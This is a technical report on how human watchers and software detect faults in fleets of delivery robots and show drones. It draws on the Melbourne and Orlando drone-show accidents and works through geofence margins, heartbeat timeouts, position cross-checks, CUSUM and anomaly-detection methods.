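Other versions credit the National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency. *The Human Ceiling*, from a company that sells video-analysis software, cites Mackworth and a 1999 document that Sandia National Laboratories wrote for the institute, but only for the much weaker claim that detection falls "below acceptable levels" after about 20 minutes. That claim includes no percentage, and someone may have added the number later.

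The figure is also hard to reconcile with the experiments. The detection rate of Mackworth's participants fell by about 10 per cent in half an hour, and they still detected most of the signals after two hours. It is unclear what missing 95 per cent of "activity" would mean, since a good watcher ignores most of what moves on a screen. Even without the figure, operators have enough reason not to rely on watching.

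### What automation leaves people to do

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating a process can make the human part of the work harder. Designers automate what they can because they consider people unreliable. People are left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, and they must also watch the machine and take over when it fails.

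People are bad at both watching for faults and taking over when one occurs. Bainbridge used Mackworth's results to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Taking over requires skill, which fades without practice, and current knowledge of what the process is doing. She noted that workers in process plants came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, which someone taking over in an emergency has no time to do.

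She also warned that automatic control can hide a growing fault by compensating for it. For example, a driverless car with a slow puncture may keep steering slightly against the pull of the tyre, so it looks normal until it can no longer hold its lane. People also get less practice with failures when automation is more reliable, so those who monitor the best systems may need the most training.

The recent experiments on rare targets fit the first half of this argument. The 2026 probe trials also fit her concern about practice, since people improved mainly on what they had rehearsed. But these experiments tested people searching pictures, not supervising vehicles or robots, so they cannot show how large the problem is in a fleet's control room. An accident with a detailed recording is more informative about that, and it also shows that noticing a fault may be the easier part.

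### Melbourne, 14 July 2023

At 6.30 p.m. on 14 July 2023, 500 small drones took off beside Victoria Harbour in Melbourne for a ten-minute light show before a sports match. Within three minutes, most of them were in the water. The pilot recorded the control computer's screen and the sound around it, so the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2*, can reconstruct the flight almost second by second.

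Each drone weighed 725 grams and followed its own programmed path, as little as 1.5 metres from its neighbours. None had collision-avoidance sensors, so the show depended on every drone being in the right place at the right time. The manufacturer, Damoda, set a wind limit of 8 metres per second (29 km/h). The night before, the wind had been well above this limit, and the crew had cut a test flight to a short hover with ten drones.

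On the evening of the show, the crew measured the wind with a hand-held instrument. The last reading, 13 minutes before launch, was 7 metres per second. The pilot pointed out that they had tested the wind only at ground level, not at the height of the show. The copilot replied that they only had to get the drones off the ground and over the dock. The operator's wind plan allowed the crew to send up a single drone to test the conditions, but the pilot did not know this, and their checklists did not mention it.

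The pilot was also very busy. The mast of a moored boat stood in the drones' way, so the pilot had to move the show, using a software function they had never used before. Even with a colleague helping by telephone, this took 18 of the last 30 minutes before launch. The ATSB estimates that someone familiar with the function would have needed about five. The copilot was the company's chief pilot but had flown only one show in the previous six months, so the pilot also took on some of the copilot's tasks.

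The crew was under pressure to launch on time. The harbour was closed to boats for only 15 minutes, and the operator said the port authority had refused a later slot. The client wanted an answer, and the operator's new chief executive had come to watch. The company had never cancelled a show because of wind. The last item on the checklist asks how confident the pilot is. When the copilot reached it, the pilot answered "terrified", and they launched a minute later.

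| Time | The drones | The crew |
|---|---|---|
| 18:30:15 | Ten-second countdown begins | Pilot gives the launch command |
| 18:30:25 | Wind reading on the screen reaches the limit | Neither pilot knows that the screen shows it |
| 18:30:36 | Some drones circle instead of hovering | Pilot remarks on it |
| 18:30:42 | More than 50 report that they are out of position | Copilot reads this from the screen |
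| 18:31:05 | Still above the launch site | Pilot warns people nearby that drones may fall on them |
| 18:31:11 | Swarm starts moving out over the water | No command to stop it |
| 18:31:33 | Upper drones fall into lower ones | Pilot sees it; three seconds later the copilot says to pause the show |
| 18:31:43 | Collisions continue | Pilot orders all drones to hold position, but has not selected any, so the command fails |
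| 18:31:48 | First autopilot failure appears | Second attempt reaches every drone still connected |
| 18:32:24 | One drone is flying away | Pilot tells the copilot to switch off its motors |
| 18:32:30 to 18:32:50 | Almost 400 lose their connection | Pilot can no longer select them to send a command |

The operator lost 427 drones in the harbour, and divers recovered 236 of them. At least 11 had crossed the geofence. Before the flight, the pilot raised the show to 126 metres, above the permitted 120. The pilot also left a safety zone of only 47 to 54 metres between the show's boundary and a public jetty, although the rules required at least 70. In the wind the drones met, more than 100 metres would have been necessary. The ATSB found that these breaches did not cause the accident but increased the danger to bystanders.

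Both crew members remarked on the trouble within half a minute of the launch command. They noticed it from the drones themselves and from the errors on the screen. The pilot later saw the collisions and the drone that was flying away. The flight was too short for the crew to tire from watching.

Neither pilot connected the errors with the wind. Most had the code "T", which means a drone is more than 0.8 metres from its target position. The software showed these in blue, the colour for errors that a pilot only needs to monitor, which is reasonable for one drone. When dozens of drones drift at once, they probably have a common cause, but the software listed the errors drone by drone. It had pop-up warnings for some events affecting several drones, such as a command that failed to reach them, but none for many drones drifting at once.

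The missing information was the wind, which the software displayed in the top right-hand corner of the screen. Version 3, which the company had received about three months before, calculated it from how far the drones were leaning and how hard their motors were working. This is close to Bainbridge's point about automation that hides a fault, since the drones were using their motors to counteract the wind, but here the software converted that motor effort into a number anyone could read. The company had given no formal training on the new version, and under its rules up to two years could have passed before it next tested a pilot on it.

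The pilot already understood the general risk. At 18:11, after the microphone picked up a gust, the pilot said that a gust like that on take-off would be a problem. Twenty minutes later, a gust did cause a problem on take-off, when the pilot had many other things to attend to.

At 18:30:35 the reading was 9.9 metres per second, clearly above the limit. The drones stayed over the launch site for another 36 seconds. Both pilots said they would have ended the show if they had seen the reading. Some drones would probably still have collided on the way down, but fewer would have ended up in the harbour.

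Once the swarm had moved out, the wind rose to 18.5 metres per second. Ordering all the drones back would have caused more collisions, because they could not avoid each other, and landing them would have put them in the water. The pilot ordered them to hold position, but the motors were already at full power and could not both hold them in place and keep them in the air, so most of them sank slowly into the harbour. The pilot faced ten autopilot failures at once, having never before seen more than one at a time.

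The drones' software gave no warning when the wind passed the limit, and the ATSB recommended that Damoda add one. But the investigators did not count the missing warning among the causes, because they could not determine whether an alarm would have both made the pilots aware of a reading they did not know existed and told them that it was too high. This seems overcautious if the alarm had displayed "wind above limit", but the doubt is fair if a number would only have turned red.

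The accident supports what Bainbridge says about taking over from automation more than what she says about watching it. Automation flew the drones, and the crew had about half a minute to explain a failure they had never seen before. The pilot had flown more than 30 shows without an incident, but that was only about six hours with this type of drone. Those flights had taught the pilot to trust the fleet. The operator now requires two fully approved pilots at every show and a test flight to measure the wind. It has also added fixed points during the launch when the crew must decide whether to continue.

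### When people see what software misses

The usual argument for having people watch is that they recognise situations that nobody programmed the software to detect, and some evidence supports this. SEN's *Trained CCTV Operators Delay Decisions for Accuracy* describes research from three British universities in which trained camera operators anticipated trouble very quickly, then waited about two seconds before judging, which reduced their false alarms. In Melbourne, the pilot could see at once that the drones were falling into each other.

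The Chandler police cordon is perhaps the best example from the street. Geofences and anomaly detectors probably would not have caught it, but almost anyone looking through the robot's camera would have understood what the police cars and shouting officers meant. As far as is known, nobody at DoorDash was watching the camera feed at the time.

The first condition is that something has to make a person look. The experiments above suggest that people are poor at deciding when to look over a long shift, and the situations that software was not built for are usually rare. Software is better at drawing attention to a unit, even if it cannot tell what is wrong. For example, it can alert staff whenever a unit stops for longer than expected, and they can decide whether the cause is a red light or people surrounding the vehicle.

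The display must also show the relevant facts in a form that people understand. A camera picture of a police cordon or the sight of drones colliding does this, but a list of 85 identical error codes doesn't. A robot that reports a false position may look normal on camera unless the watcher compares the street in the picture with the street on the map.

People also need to know what the unit is supposed to be doing, which the cyclist in Northampton did not. Finally, they need enough time to act and a command that still works. The crew in Melbourne had neither by the time they understood how serious the situation was. Staff have minutes to act if a delivery robot has stopped at a kerb, but perhaps two seconds if it is rolling into a junction, which is as long as the trained camera operators took to decide.

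Some faults never trigger an alert because the software detects nothing odd, as probably happened at the red light in Tallinn. Staff can look for these faults by briefly checking each unit at regular intervals. If they check every unit once every *T* minutes and miss a visible fault with probability *m* each time, the average detection delay is *T*(½ + *m*/(1 − *m*)) minutes. The first term is the average wait until the next check, and the second is the time added by checks that miss the fault.

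If a person checks each robot every 20 minutes and misses 7 per cent of faults, the rate Wolfe and colleagues measured for common targets, it takes about 11 and a half minutes on average to notice a fault. At the 30 per cent they measured for rare targets, it takes almost 19. The real delay could be longer, because a person who has overlooked a fault once may well overlook it again for the same reason. Checks like these are useful for a robot stuck behind a hedge but far too slow for one about to cross a road.

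## How can software tell that a machine has left its area or gone silent?

Software can check every unit in a fleet once a second. The simplest checks test whether a unit is inside its area, whether it is making progress and whether its messages still arrive. These checks are easy to program, but it is harder to decide how far a unit may go, or how long it may stand still or stay silent, before the software raises an alarm.

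### Drawing the boundary

Operators usually store a geofence as a polygon, a list of corner points joined by straight lines. To test whether a unit is inside, the software draws a line from the unit's reported position to a point far outside the polygon and counts the edges it crosses. An odd number means the unit is inside, and an even number means it is outside. This works even for an irregular shape, such as a campus with a car park cut out of one side.

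The reported position is never exact. Suppose a robot drives along a path two metres inside the fence, and its position readings scatter with a standard deviation of two metres towards and away from the fence. About 16 per cent of the readings will then fall outside, or roughly 570 an hour at one reading a second. If the operator moves the alarm line four metres outwards, only about five readings an hour will fall beyond it, but a robot that really leaves can go four metres further before triggering the alarm. Waiting for several outside readings in a row also reduces false alarms, but it is less effective near a building that reflects satellite signals, which can push every reading the same way for minutes.

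Where leaving the area would be dangerous, the alarm line has to move inwards, so that the unit can stop before it reaches the real limit. The margin it needs is

*m* = *kσ* + *vτ* + *v*²/(2*a*)

where *σ* is the standard deviation of the position error, *k* is the number of standard deviations the operator wants to allow for, *v* is the speed, *τ* is the time between crossing the line and braking, and *a* is the deceleration. Take a delivery robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second, starts braking after one second and slows by 1 metre per second every second. With a position error of one metre and *k* = 2, it needs 4.6 metres. Many pavements are narrower than that, so a geofence of this kind cannot keep a robot off the road, and the robot has to detect the kerb with its own sensors. A road-going unit at 32 km/h that brakes three times as hard needs about 24 metres.

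### Measuring progress

To detect a stuck machine, the software finds the point on the planned route nearest the machine, measures how far along the route that point is, and compares that distance with the plan. A robot that travels at 1.5 metres per second should cover 90 metres in a minute. The operator might set an alarm for any robot that has advanced less than 10 metres in the last minute, unless its task includes a wait. Waits also need a time limit, since a robot that has been waiting for a green light for 20 minutes probably has a problem.

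Distance gained along the route is a better measure of progress than wheel rotation or the sum of the distances between successive position readings. A check based on wheel rotation would have recorded steady progress for the two robots at the kerb in Turku. Adding up the distances between readings can also make a stationary robot appear to move. If each reading is off by a random metre or so in each direction, the robot appears to move about 1.8 metres every second, or more than 100 metres a minute. Measuring distance gained along the route also reveals when a machine is driving in circles.

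Many robots already calculate the data needed to detect that they are stuck. A program listing in *Difficulties in integrating my robot with Open-RMF* shows that a moving robot running ROS 2, a widely used set of robot software, reports the distance remaining, the estimated time remaining and the number of times it has tried to free itself. On a normal trip, the estimated time falls by about a minute every minute. If it has stayed the same for five minutes while the number of attempts has risen, the robot is very likely stuck.

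### How long to wait for a heartbeat

Networks lose messages, and raising an alarm after every missed heartbeat would produce far too many false alarms, so operators usually wait for several misses in a row. Suppose each unit sends one message a second and the network loses 5 per cent of them, independently of one another. If an alarm requires *k* misses in a row, a false alarm occurs when one message arrives and the next *k* do not. The expected number of false alarms per unit per day is *N*(1 − *p*)*p*ᵏ, where *N* is the 86,400 messages sent in a day and *p* is the share lost.

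| Misses before the alarm | False alarms per unit per day | False alarms per day, 1,000 units | Distance a unit at 32 km/h covers meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 205 | 205,000 | 18 m |
| 3 | 10 | 10,300 | 27 m |
| 4 | 0.5 | 510 | 36 m |
| 5 | 0.03 | 26 | 44 m |
| 6 | 0.001 | 1.3 | 53 m |

Each extra second of waiting cuts false alarms by a factor of 20. On these figures, an operator with 1,000 units can reduce false alarms to about one a day by waiting only six seconds.

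Message losses on real networks aren't independent, because the cause of one lost message usually affects the next. A robot that drives behind a building or into a lift loses every message until it comes out. achille (2020), a user of a robotics forum, asked in *[RMF] Fault tolerance?* how fleet software copes with Wi-Fi dead zones and with a network that goes down for ten minutes. A unit that reports every second would miss 600 messages in a row during such an outage, which would practically never happen if the losses were independent.

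Even much shorter outages make the calculation wrong. If a link works perfectly 95 per cent of the time and loses everything during outages that last ten seconds on average, the overall loss is still 5 per cent, but each unit has 432 outages a day. If each outage has a one in ten chance of ending every second, about 280 of them will last for five messages or more, causing about 11,000 times as many alarms as the table gives for five misses. To get back to 26 alarms a day across the fleet, the operator would have to wait about a minute and a half before raising one. In that time, a unit at 32 km/h can travel more than 800 metres.

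In these false alarms the unit is healthy, but its link has failed, and staff can't send it commands until the link returns. An operator can therefore use two timeouts. After a few seconds the software marks the unit as unreachable and gives it no new work, and after a longer wait it calls a person. The longer wait can vary by location. If robots normally take 40 seconds to cross an underpass without coverage, the software can allow a minute there and much less on an open street.

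Units also don't always fail separately, because an outage can silence many at once. If hundreds go silent within the same few seconds, the most likely cause is the network or the operator's own server, and staff need a single alarm about that instead of hundreds about individual units.

A heartbeat shows little more than that the program sending it is running. A robot's communication program can keep sending heartbeats on time after its navigation program has frozen. To detect this, the navigation program can add one to a counter on every cycle, and the communication program can include that counter in each heartbeat. The monitoring software can then raise an alarm when the number stops changing.

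### When the reported position is wrong

Geofences and progress checks both use the position the unit reports. If a robot's software places it on the correct pavement when it is a street away, the robot passes both checks.

A unit can also stray because it has miscalculated its position. On 29 March 2025, one of 540 drones in a light show in Durham, England, climbed out of formation. *Uvify IFO* (2025), a bulletin from the UK's Air Accidents Investigation Branch, reports that vibration, possibly from a worn motor, had corrupted the drone's estimates of its position and height. Its software calculated that it was descending, so it added thrust. The drone rose to 196 metres, outside its geofence, where its motors cut out automatically.

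The fence eventually worked, but by then the drone was too high to come down safely inside the cleared area. A fall from that height takes at least six seconds. The drone landed in a hedge 50 metres beyond the safety zone, which extended 60 metres from the flying area. A fence that stops a drone by cutting its motors needs a margin for the fall as well as for the position error. The operator kept a larger safety zone until it could fix the fault, and planned to inspect the motors of all its drones.

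The standard remedy for a wrong position is to compare two sources that are unlikely to be wrong in the same way, such as satellite positioning and a count of wheel turns. Some disagreement is normal, so the software has to judge whether it is too large. It calculates

*d*² = *r*ᵀ*S*⁻¹*r*

where *r* is the disagreement between the two positions, written as a distance east and a distance north, and *S* describes how much disagreement is normal in each direction. In words, the formula measures the disagreement in multiples of what is normal, then squares it. When the errors in the two directions are unrelated, it is simply the eastward disagreement divided by its standard deviation, squared, plus the same for north.

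If the two positions are 3 metres apart and the standard deviation is 1 metre in each direction, *d*² is 9. In two dimensions, a healthy unit's *d*² exceeds 9.21 on only 1 per cent of checks, so software using that threshold accepts a gap of 3 metres but rejects one of 3.1. The formula is most useful when accuracy differs by direction. In a long corridor, a laser scanner locates a robot precisely between the walls but only roughly along them. If the standard deviations are 0.1 metres across the corridor and 2 metres along it, a gap of half a metre sideways gives a *d*² of 25 and raises an alarm, while a gap of 3 metres lengthwise gives 2.25 and does not.

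At one check a second, a false-alarm rate of one per cent means 864 false alarms per unit per day. To have only one a day across 1,000 units, the operator would need a threshold of about 36.5, or a gap of 6 metres. Even that threshold is enough only if errors are independent and follow a bell curve, and satellite positioning among tall buildings produces large errors more often than a bell curve predicts.

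The test can miss slow drift. Many units combine their sources by predicting the next position from wheel turns and then moving the prediction part of the way, say a fifth, towards the new satellite reading. Suppose the satellite position starts to drift by 10 centimetres a second. The estimate follows about half a metre behind, so with a standard deviation of 1 metre, *d*² settles at about 0.25, far below any sensible threshold. After ten minutes the estimate is about 60 metres from the true position, yet every check has passed. An attacker could use the same weakness to mislead a unit.

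A separate wheel-based position, which the satellite readings never correct, helps only in part because wheel counts drift too. If the standard deviation of their error is 2 per cent of the distance travelled, it grows by 3 centimetres a second for a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second. The threshold of 9.21 allows about three standard deviations, so the permitted gap between the two positions grows by 9 centimetres a second. A satellite drift of 5 centimetres a second would never trigger the alarm, although after an hour the robot would be 180 metres from where the map shows it. To catch such a drift, the robot needs an occasional fix whose error doesn't grow with time, such as a marker at a known door or contact with its charging dock.

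A second source of position data is also useless if the part that should switch to it fails. On 11 December 2025, an experimental drone on a test flight over Salisbury Plain, a military training area in England, breached its geofence shortly after launch. AAIB's *Experimental Drone Variant 4J* (2026) reports that the navigation module under test was faulty. It also controlled the switch to alternatives such as GPS, so the drone could not use them. The ground operator confirmed that the drone was not over a populated area and then ended the flight, which destroyed the drone. Afterwards, the company built the switching logic into the flight control system and added a clear alert for the pilot when position data look wrong.

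### What fleet software does with these checks

Two publicly documented systems show how much of this detection comes built in. One is VDA 5050, a standard from the German car and machinery industries for messages between mobile robots and the central program that directs them, called the fleet control. The robots it covers mainly carry goods in factories and warehouses. The latest version, VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026), defines one error for leaving the corridor around a planned path and another for entering a blocked zone. A robot that reports either error must stop driving. A robot counts as entering a blocked zone when any part of it or its load crosses the boundary, even if its centre is still outside.

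The robot makes these checks itself, using its own position estimate, and also determines when it has passed a point on its route. The standard defines an error for a robot that has lost its position and ranks it at the highest of four levels, but a robot can send this error only if its software detects the loss. A robot with a precise but wrong position estimate would send no error. The fleet control could check the robot's reported position against another source, such as ceiling cameras, but the standard doesn't require this. VDA states that the document is not a safety standard.

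Under VDA 5050, software can detect a silent robot in two ways. First, the message server exchanges a heartbeat with each robot. If the connection breaks unexpectedly, the server publishes a "last will", a notice the robot left with it in advance. VDA tells implementers not to use this notice to check a robot's health. Second, each robot sends a state message with its errors, its progress and, if it can determine one, its position. It must send this message whenever something relevant changes, such as an error or a newly passed point, and otherwise at least every 30 seconds.

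A robot does not have to send a message just because its position has changed, so on a long straight, a robot moving at 1.5 metres per second could travel 45 metres between reports and still comply with the standard. If the fleet control waited for three missed reports, it would take up to a minute and a half to notice that the reports had stopped. The robot might well be moving during that time, since the standard has a disconnected robot continue to the last point the fleet control had cleared. Operators who want a shorter delay can have their robots report more often or use the standard's optional high-frequency position messages.

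Open-RMF is free software that schedules and routes robots from different makers in shared buildings. It represents the permitted routes as a navigation graph, a set of points joined by lanes. In *Handling 'No path found for robot'*, cwrx777 asked how other programs could learn that a robot was off the graph, for instance after someone had pushed it aside. The developer mxgrey replied that Open-RMF opens an issue, which appears in the robot's state message. The operator's own programmers have to add any further response, such as calling a member of staff. cwrx777 then explained that the robot was actually on the graph but was stuck because it had no open route to its goal, and Open-RMF kept retrying.

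A setting determines how far a robot can be from a lane before it counts as lost. In *About the max_waypoint_merge_distance*, Stella gave the demonstration values as 0.1 metres from a lane and 0.5 metres from a point. mxgrey replied that with larger values the software would treat the lanes as wider than they are, and might send a robot straight towards a point on the other side of a wall. Raising the setting to stop nuisance alarms therefore also makes route planning worse.

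Open-RMF reacts to some deviations by calculating a new route, which can hide a problem. MrOCW's *Exiting lift at destination floor* describes a robot that took a lift from the first floor to the sixth and then kept returning to the lift instead of leaving it. Each time, Open-RMF requested a new plan and logged that the robot was "too far from its commanded path". The robot was moving and connected but never arrived, so only a check on its progress over several minutes would have caught the problem.

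Progress data can be wrong too. In *Planner skipps waypoints (cuts path)*, Thazz (2021) held a robot in place and found that each new plan left out a few more points from the start of its route. According to mxgrey, a modified program on the robot did not report the whole remaining path, so Open-RMF calculated that the robot had advanced. A progress check should therefore use measured positions rather than the list of points still to visit.

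ROSCon's *The State of Open RMF* describes a feature that takes a broken robot out of service and passes its queued tasks to others in the fleet. A reply in *Handling Robot Breakdowns in Open RMF* confirms that programmers can automate this so that it happens as soon as the robot sends a breakdown signal. If the robot has stopped in a space that only one robot may use at a time, a person still has to release that space. A robot with a flat battery sends no breakdown signal, so the operator needs a heartbeat timeout to generate one.

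### Orlando, 21 December 2024

All these checks compare a unit with a plan or a boundary, so they depend on someone having entered the right one. The company Sky Elements prepared 500 drones for a holiday light show over Lake Eola in Orlando, Florida. Soon after take-off some of them collided, and one hit a seven-year-old boy in the face and chest, injuring him so badly that he needed open-heart surgery.

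The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report* describes the last minutes before the launch. About five drones would not accept their launch data. The crew worked on the Wi-Fi and restarted the whole fleet. All systems then showed green except on two drones, which the crew removed. As the others took off, their layers did not rise evenly. Nobody had sent the file containing the final flight paths. The green status evidently showed that a drone was connected and ready to fly, but did not confirm that it had the right path.

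The board published its final report on 15 September 2026. According to WDBO's *NTSB* (2026), the report gives the probable cause as the pilot's failure to centre the show over the drones' actual position. The centre was about 5 metres off, so the software assigned drones to the wrong flight paths and some crossed during take-off. When the pilot adjusted the centre, only 498 of the 500 drones received the change.

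The pilot had also entered a heading that was off by about 7 degrees. A rotation of that size moves a point by about 12 metres if it is 100 metres from the pivot. The investigators found that the errors in position had brought the show about 18 metres closer to the spectators.

The geofence could not reveal this error because the same wrong entry had misplaced both the flight paths and the fence around them, which is known as a common-cause failure. According to the preliminary report, the rotation put the fence too close to the audience. The drones could therefore be inside their fence and still be in the wrong place.

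The fence was also too loose. Twelve days earlier, Sky Elements had reduced the permitted gap between the show and the fence from 5 metres to 1, but the pilot's laptop still had the old setting, which let a drone stray 4 metres further before it crossed the fence. This probably mattered less than the 18-metre shift. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) reports that the drone that hit the boy reached 66 mph (106 km/h) before it crossed the fence. A drone travelling at that speed covers the extra 4 metres in about 0.14 seconds.

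Software could probably have caught the misplaced centre before launch, because the drones had measured their approximate positions. Averaging the reported positions of 500 drones cancels most of their individual errors, though not the errors they share. Even if the shared error had a standard deviation of one metre, a 5-metre gap between the average and the planned centre would give a *d*² of 25, well above 9.21. Comparing the files on the drones with the file on the laptop would also have revealed the missing flight paths and the two drones without the change.

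The investigators found that Sky Elements had no formal process for a second person to verify the critical settings. The pilot, who had flown about 300 shows in three years, told them that another five or ten minutes and one more run through the checklist might have been enough to catch the error. Sky Elements says it now requires two certified pilots at every show, signed checklists, independent verification of the settings, larger safety zones and locked flight settings. The second pilot will catch a wrongly entered centre only by checking it against the launch site, because rereading the screen would show the same wrong value.

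## How can software tell that a machine is behaving abnormally?

Checks on position, progress and heartbeats miss a delivery robot whose left motor is slowly failing, as long as it still arrives roughly on time. To catch that kind of fault, an anomaly detector needs to compare the robot's data with a baseline for a healthy unit. The baseline can come from a formula, stored examples of normal operation, a neural network trained on such examples, or a general-purpose model trained on pictures and text. The faults a detector misses depend largely on which of these it uses.

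### Adding up small errors

The oldest approach is to predict each reading and compare it with the measured value. A robot's speed, its load and the slope of the pavement largely determine how much current its motors draw, so software can calculate the expected current and subtract it from the measured current. A large error is easy to spot. A worn bearing causes an error small enough to look like noise in any one reading, but unlike noise, it always has the same sign.

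In 1954 the British statistician E. S. Page published a method for finding such shifts in factory quality control. The method, CUSUM (short for cumulative sum), keeps a running total *S*. After each reading the software calculates

*S* = max(0, *S* + *x* − *k*)

where *x* is the latest error and *k* is a fixed allowance. It raises an alarm when *S* exceeds a level *h*. A healthy unit's errors average zero, so the allowance keeps pulling the total back down. The total can't fall below zero, because otherwise a long healthy period would build up a credit that hid a later fault. A common choice for *k* is half the shift that the operator wants to detect.

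Suppose the software measures errors in standard deviations, with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4. In this series, a fault begins at the fifth reading and raises the average error by about one standard deviation.

| Reading | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error *x* | 0.3 | −0.8 | 0.6 | −0.2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Total *S* | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 2.4 | 3.5 | 4.2 |

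The alarm comes at the tenth reading, the sixth since the fault began. No single error reached two standard deviations, which a healthy unit exceeds about once in 44 readings.

A fleet needs a much higher alarm level than 4. The next table uses a standard approximation and assumes one reading a second, with independent errors that follow a bell curve. The delay is for a fault that shifts the average by one standard deviation.

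| Alarm level *h* | Average time between false alarms, one unit | False alarms per day, 1,000 units | Average detection delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 5.6 minutes | 256,000 | 8 seconds |
| 10 | 39 hours | 610 | 20 seconds |
| 16.4 | 985 days | 1 | 33 seconds |

A detector that checks each reading separately would need a threshold of about 5.6 standard deviations to limit false alarms to one a day across the fleet. It would then take five days on average to detect the same fault, because even a faulty unit would rarely produce an error that large.

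CUSUM would also help detect the slow satellite drift that can pull a robot 60 metres off course in ten minutes without failing a check. That drift leaves a steady disagreement of half a standard deviation. With *k* = 0.25 and *h* of about 31, CUSUM would raise an alarm after roughly two minutes, when the robot was about 12 metres off course. But satellite errors near tall buildings are not independent, and they can make the total climb as a fault would.

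CUSUM tends to miss brief events. At the highest level in the table, a jolt that affects only one reading would have to be about 17 standard deviations to raise an alarm by itself. Operators can run a simple threshold alongside CUSUM to catch these events. CUSUM is also poor at finding errors smaller than *k*, since the allowance cancels them.

Another objection is that methods such as CUSUM assume a steady signal, so on factory robots they raise a false alarm at every change of movement. Bonsergent-Brachet, Read and Abboud (2026) make this claim in *Geometric Attractor Monitoring* when reviewing earlier methods, but do not test it. It is plausible if the software feeds raw motor readings into the formula, since a robot that starts to climb a ramp draws more current and keeps drawing it. It is much less plausible if the software predicts the extra current and adds up only the prediction errors,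 although a movement that starts slightly later than predicted would still cause a burst of errors.

### Measuring the distance from normal

When behaviour is too varied to predict with a formula, software can store examples of normal data and measure how far each new reading is from them.

For a machine with several normal states, software should measure how far a reading is from the nearest normal example, rather than from the average. Suppose a robot normally either stands still and draws 0.2 amps or drives at 1.5 metres per second and draws 2 amps. If its wheels jam, it may stand still and draw 2 amps. Each value is normal by itself, and on a graph of speed against current, the jammed robot is exactly as far from the average of the two normal states as they are (1.17 in these units). But it is 1.5 from the nearest normal example, whereas a healthy robot would be close to zero.

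The same rule works for images. Santhanam, Mitrevski and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies*, applied it to a laboratory robot arm that reached for a door handle, with a camera on its wrist. A neural network converts each image into 2,048 numbers, arranged so that similar images get similar numbers. The software stores these numbers for images from normal runs and flags a new image if

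min *d*(*z*, *z*ₖ) > *τ*

where *z* is the new image's list of numbers, *z*ₖ is any stored list, *d* is the distance between them and *τ* is the threshold. In words, it flags an image whose nearest normal example is too far away.

The researchers collected 3,700 normal images and used another 692, a fifth of them abnormal, to choose the threshold. The abnormal images showed a hand or object blocking the view, or the arm off its path. On 467 new images, the detector caught 79 of the 96 abnormal ones (82.3 per cent) and wrongly flagged 28 of the 371 normal ones (7.5 per cent), so 73.8 per cent of its alarms were correct. At its processing rate of 15 images a second, it would flag about one normal image every second. Many false alarms came from images blurred by the arm's own motion, so they would probably come in bursts.

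The detector also missed a collision between the gripper and the handle. Such misses are typical of the method, presumably because a gripper pressing on a handle looks much like one that has just reached it. Santhanam and colleagues suggest adding force or sound data.

Even this imperfect detector helped the robot. When it raised an alarm, the arm paused for a few seconds, then moved slightly if the problem remained, then went back to a new starting position. In trials with deliberate disturbances, the arm succeeded in 15 of 20 with the detector and none of 20 without it. The benefit was much less clear on a second arm, which put a toy apple in a bowl. It succeeded in 15 of 25 disturbed trials with the detector and 12 of 25 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A false alarm delays an arm by a few seconds, but the same detector would be unusable in a fleet where every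 alarm goes to a person.

Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues use a simpler measure for wear in factory robots. Their software takes the difference between a joint's commanded and measured torque and treats three successive values as a point in three-dimensional space. It divides that space into a million boxes and marks every box that contains a reading from the healthy joint. Later it calculates the share of the last 5,000 readings that fell in unmarked boxes. A rising share suggests wear, and each joint has its own count, so maintenance staff know which one to inspect.

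Bonsergent-Brachet and colleagues tested the box method on up to three years of recorded data from 21 robots in a car maker's fleet of about 5,000. Five of the 21 had broken down. The box method scored 0.70 on an average of five measures, such as how steadily the indicator rose over time and how similar its final value was across the failed robots. An autoencoder, a type of neural network, scored 0.46, and the best other statistical method scored 0.66. The measures do not include detection rate or detection delay, and the researchers warn that scores based on five failures are only indicative. On a simulated machine, the box method scored about the same as another method, 0.990 against 0.991.

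The method is intended for slow changes. At five readings a second, 5,000 readings take about 17 minutes. The robot must also keep doing the same work, because a healthy robot given a new task will visit unmarked boxes. A delivery robot gets a new route several times a day, so an operator would have to collect normal data from many routes before this kind of detector became useful.

### Learning to rebuild or predict the data

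An autoencoder compresses a stretch of data into a few numbers and then tries to rebuild the original from them. If it is trained only on normal data, it learns a way of compressing that works for normal data but rebuilds unfamiliar data badly. The software uses the size of the error as the anomaly score.

In *Anomaly detection for generic failure monitoring in robotic assembly, screwing and manipulation*, Grambow, Fenner and colleagues (2025) tested several autoencoders on robot arms that inserted plugs, drove screws and polished metal. The data included forces, torques and joint movements, recorded 500 times a second. The researchers created faults such as a missing screw, a blocked hole, a rotated plug and the wrong grade of sandpaper. Each task had 20 to 140 normal runs and 40 or 50 with faults.

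The detectors achieved an AUROC above 0.96 for plugging and screwing. AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen faulty sample a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen normal one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In polishing, the detectors reliably found severe faults but missed subtler ones. This is the typical weakness of the method, because a slightly wrong movement can be similar enough to a normal one for the network to reconstruct it well.

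A detector with an AUROC of 0.96 can still miss many faults or raise many false alarms in a fleet. If the anomaly scores of normal and faulty samples followed bell curves of equal width, it would catch 56 per cent of faulty samples at a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, and only 27 per cent at a rate of one in 1,000. The detector would have many chances to catch a lasting fault, but at one check a second, even the lower rate would mean about 86 false alarms per unit per day.

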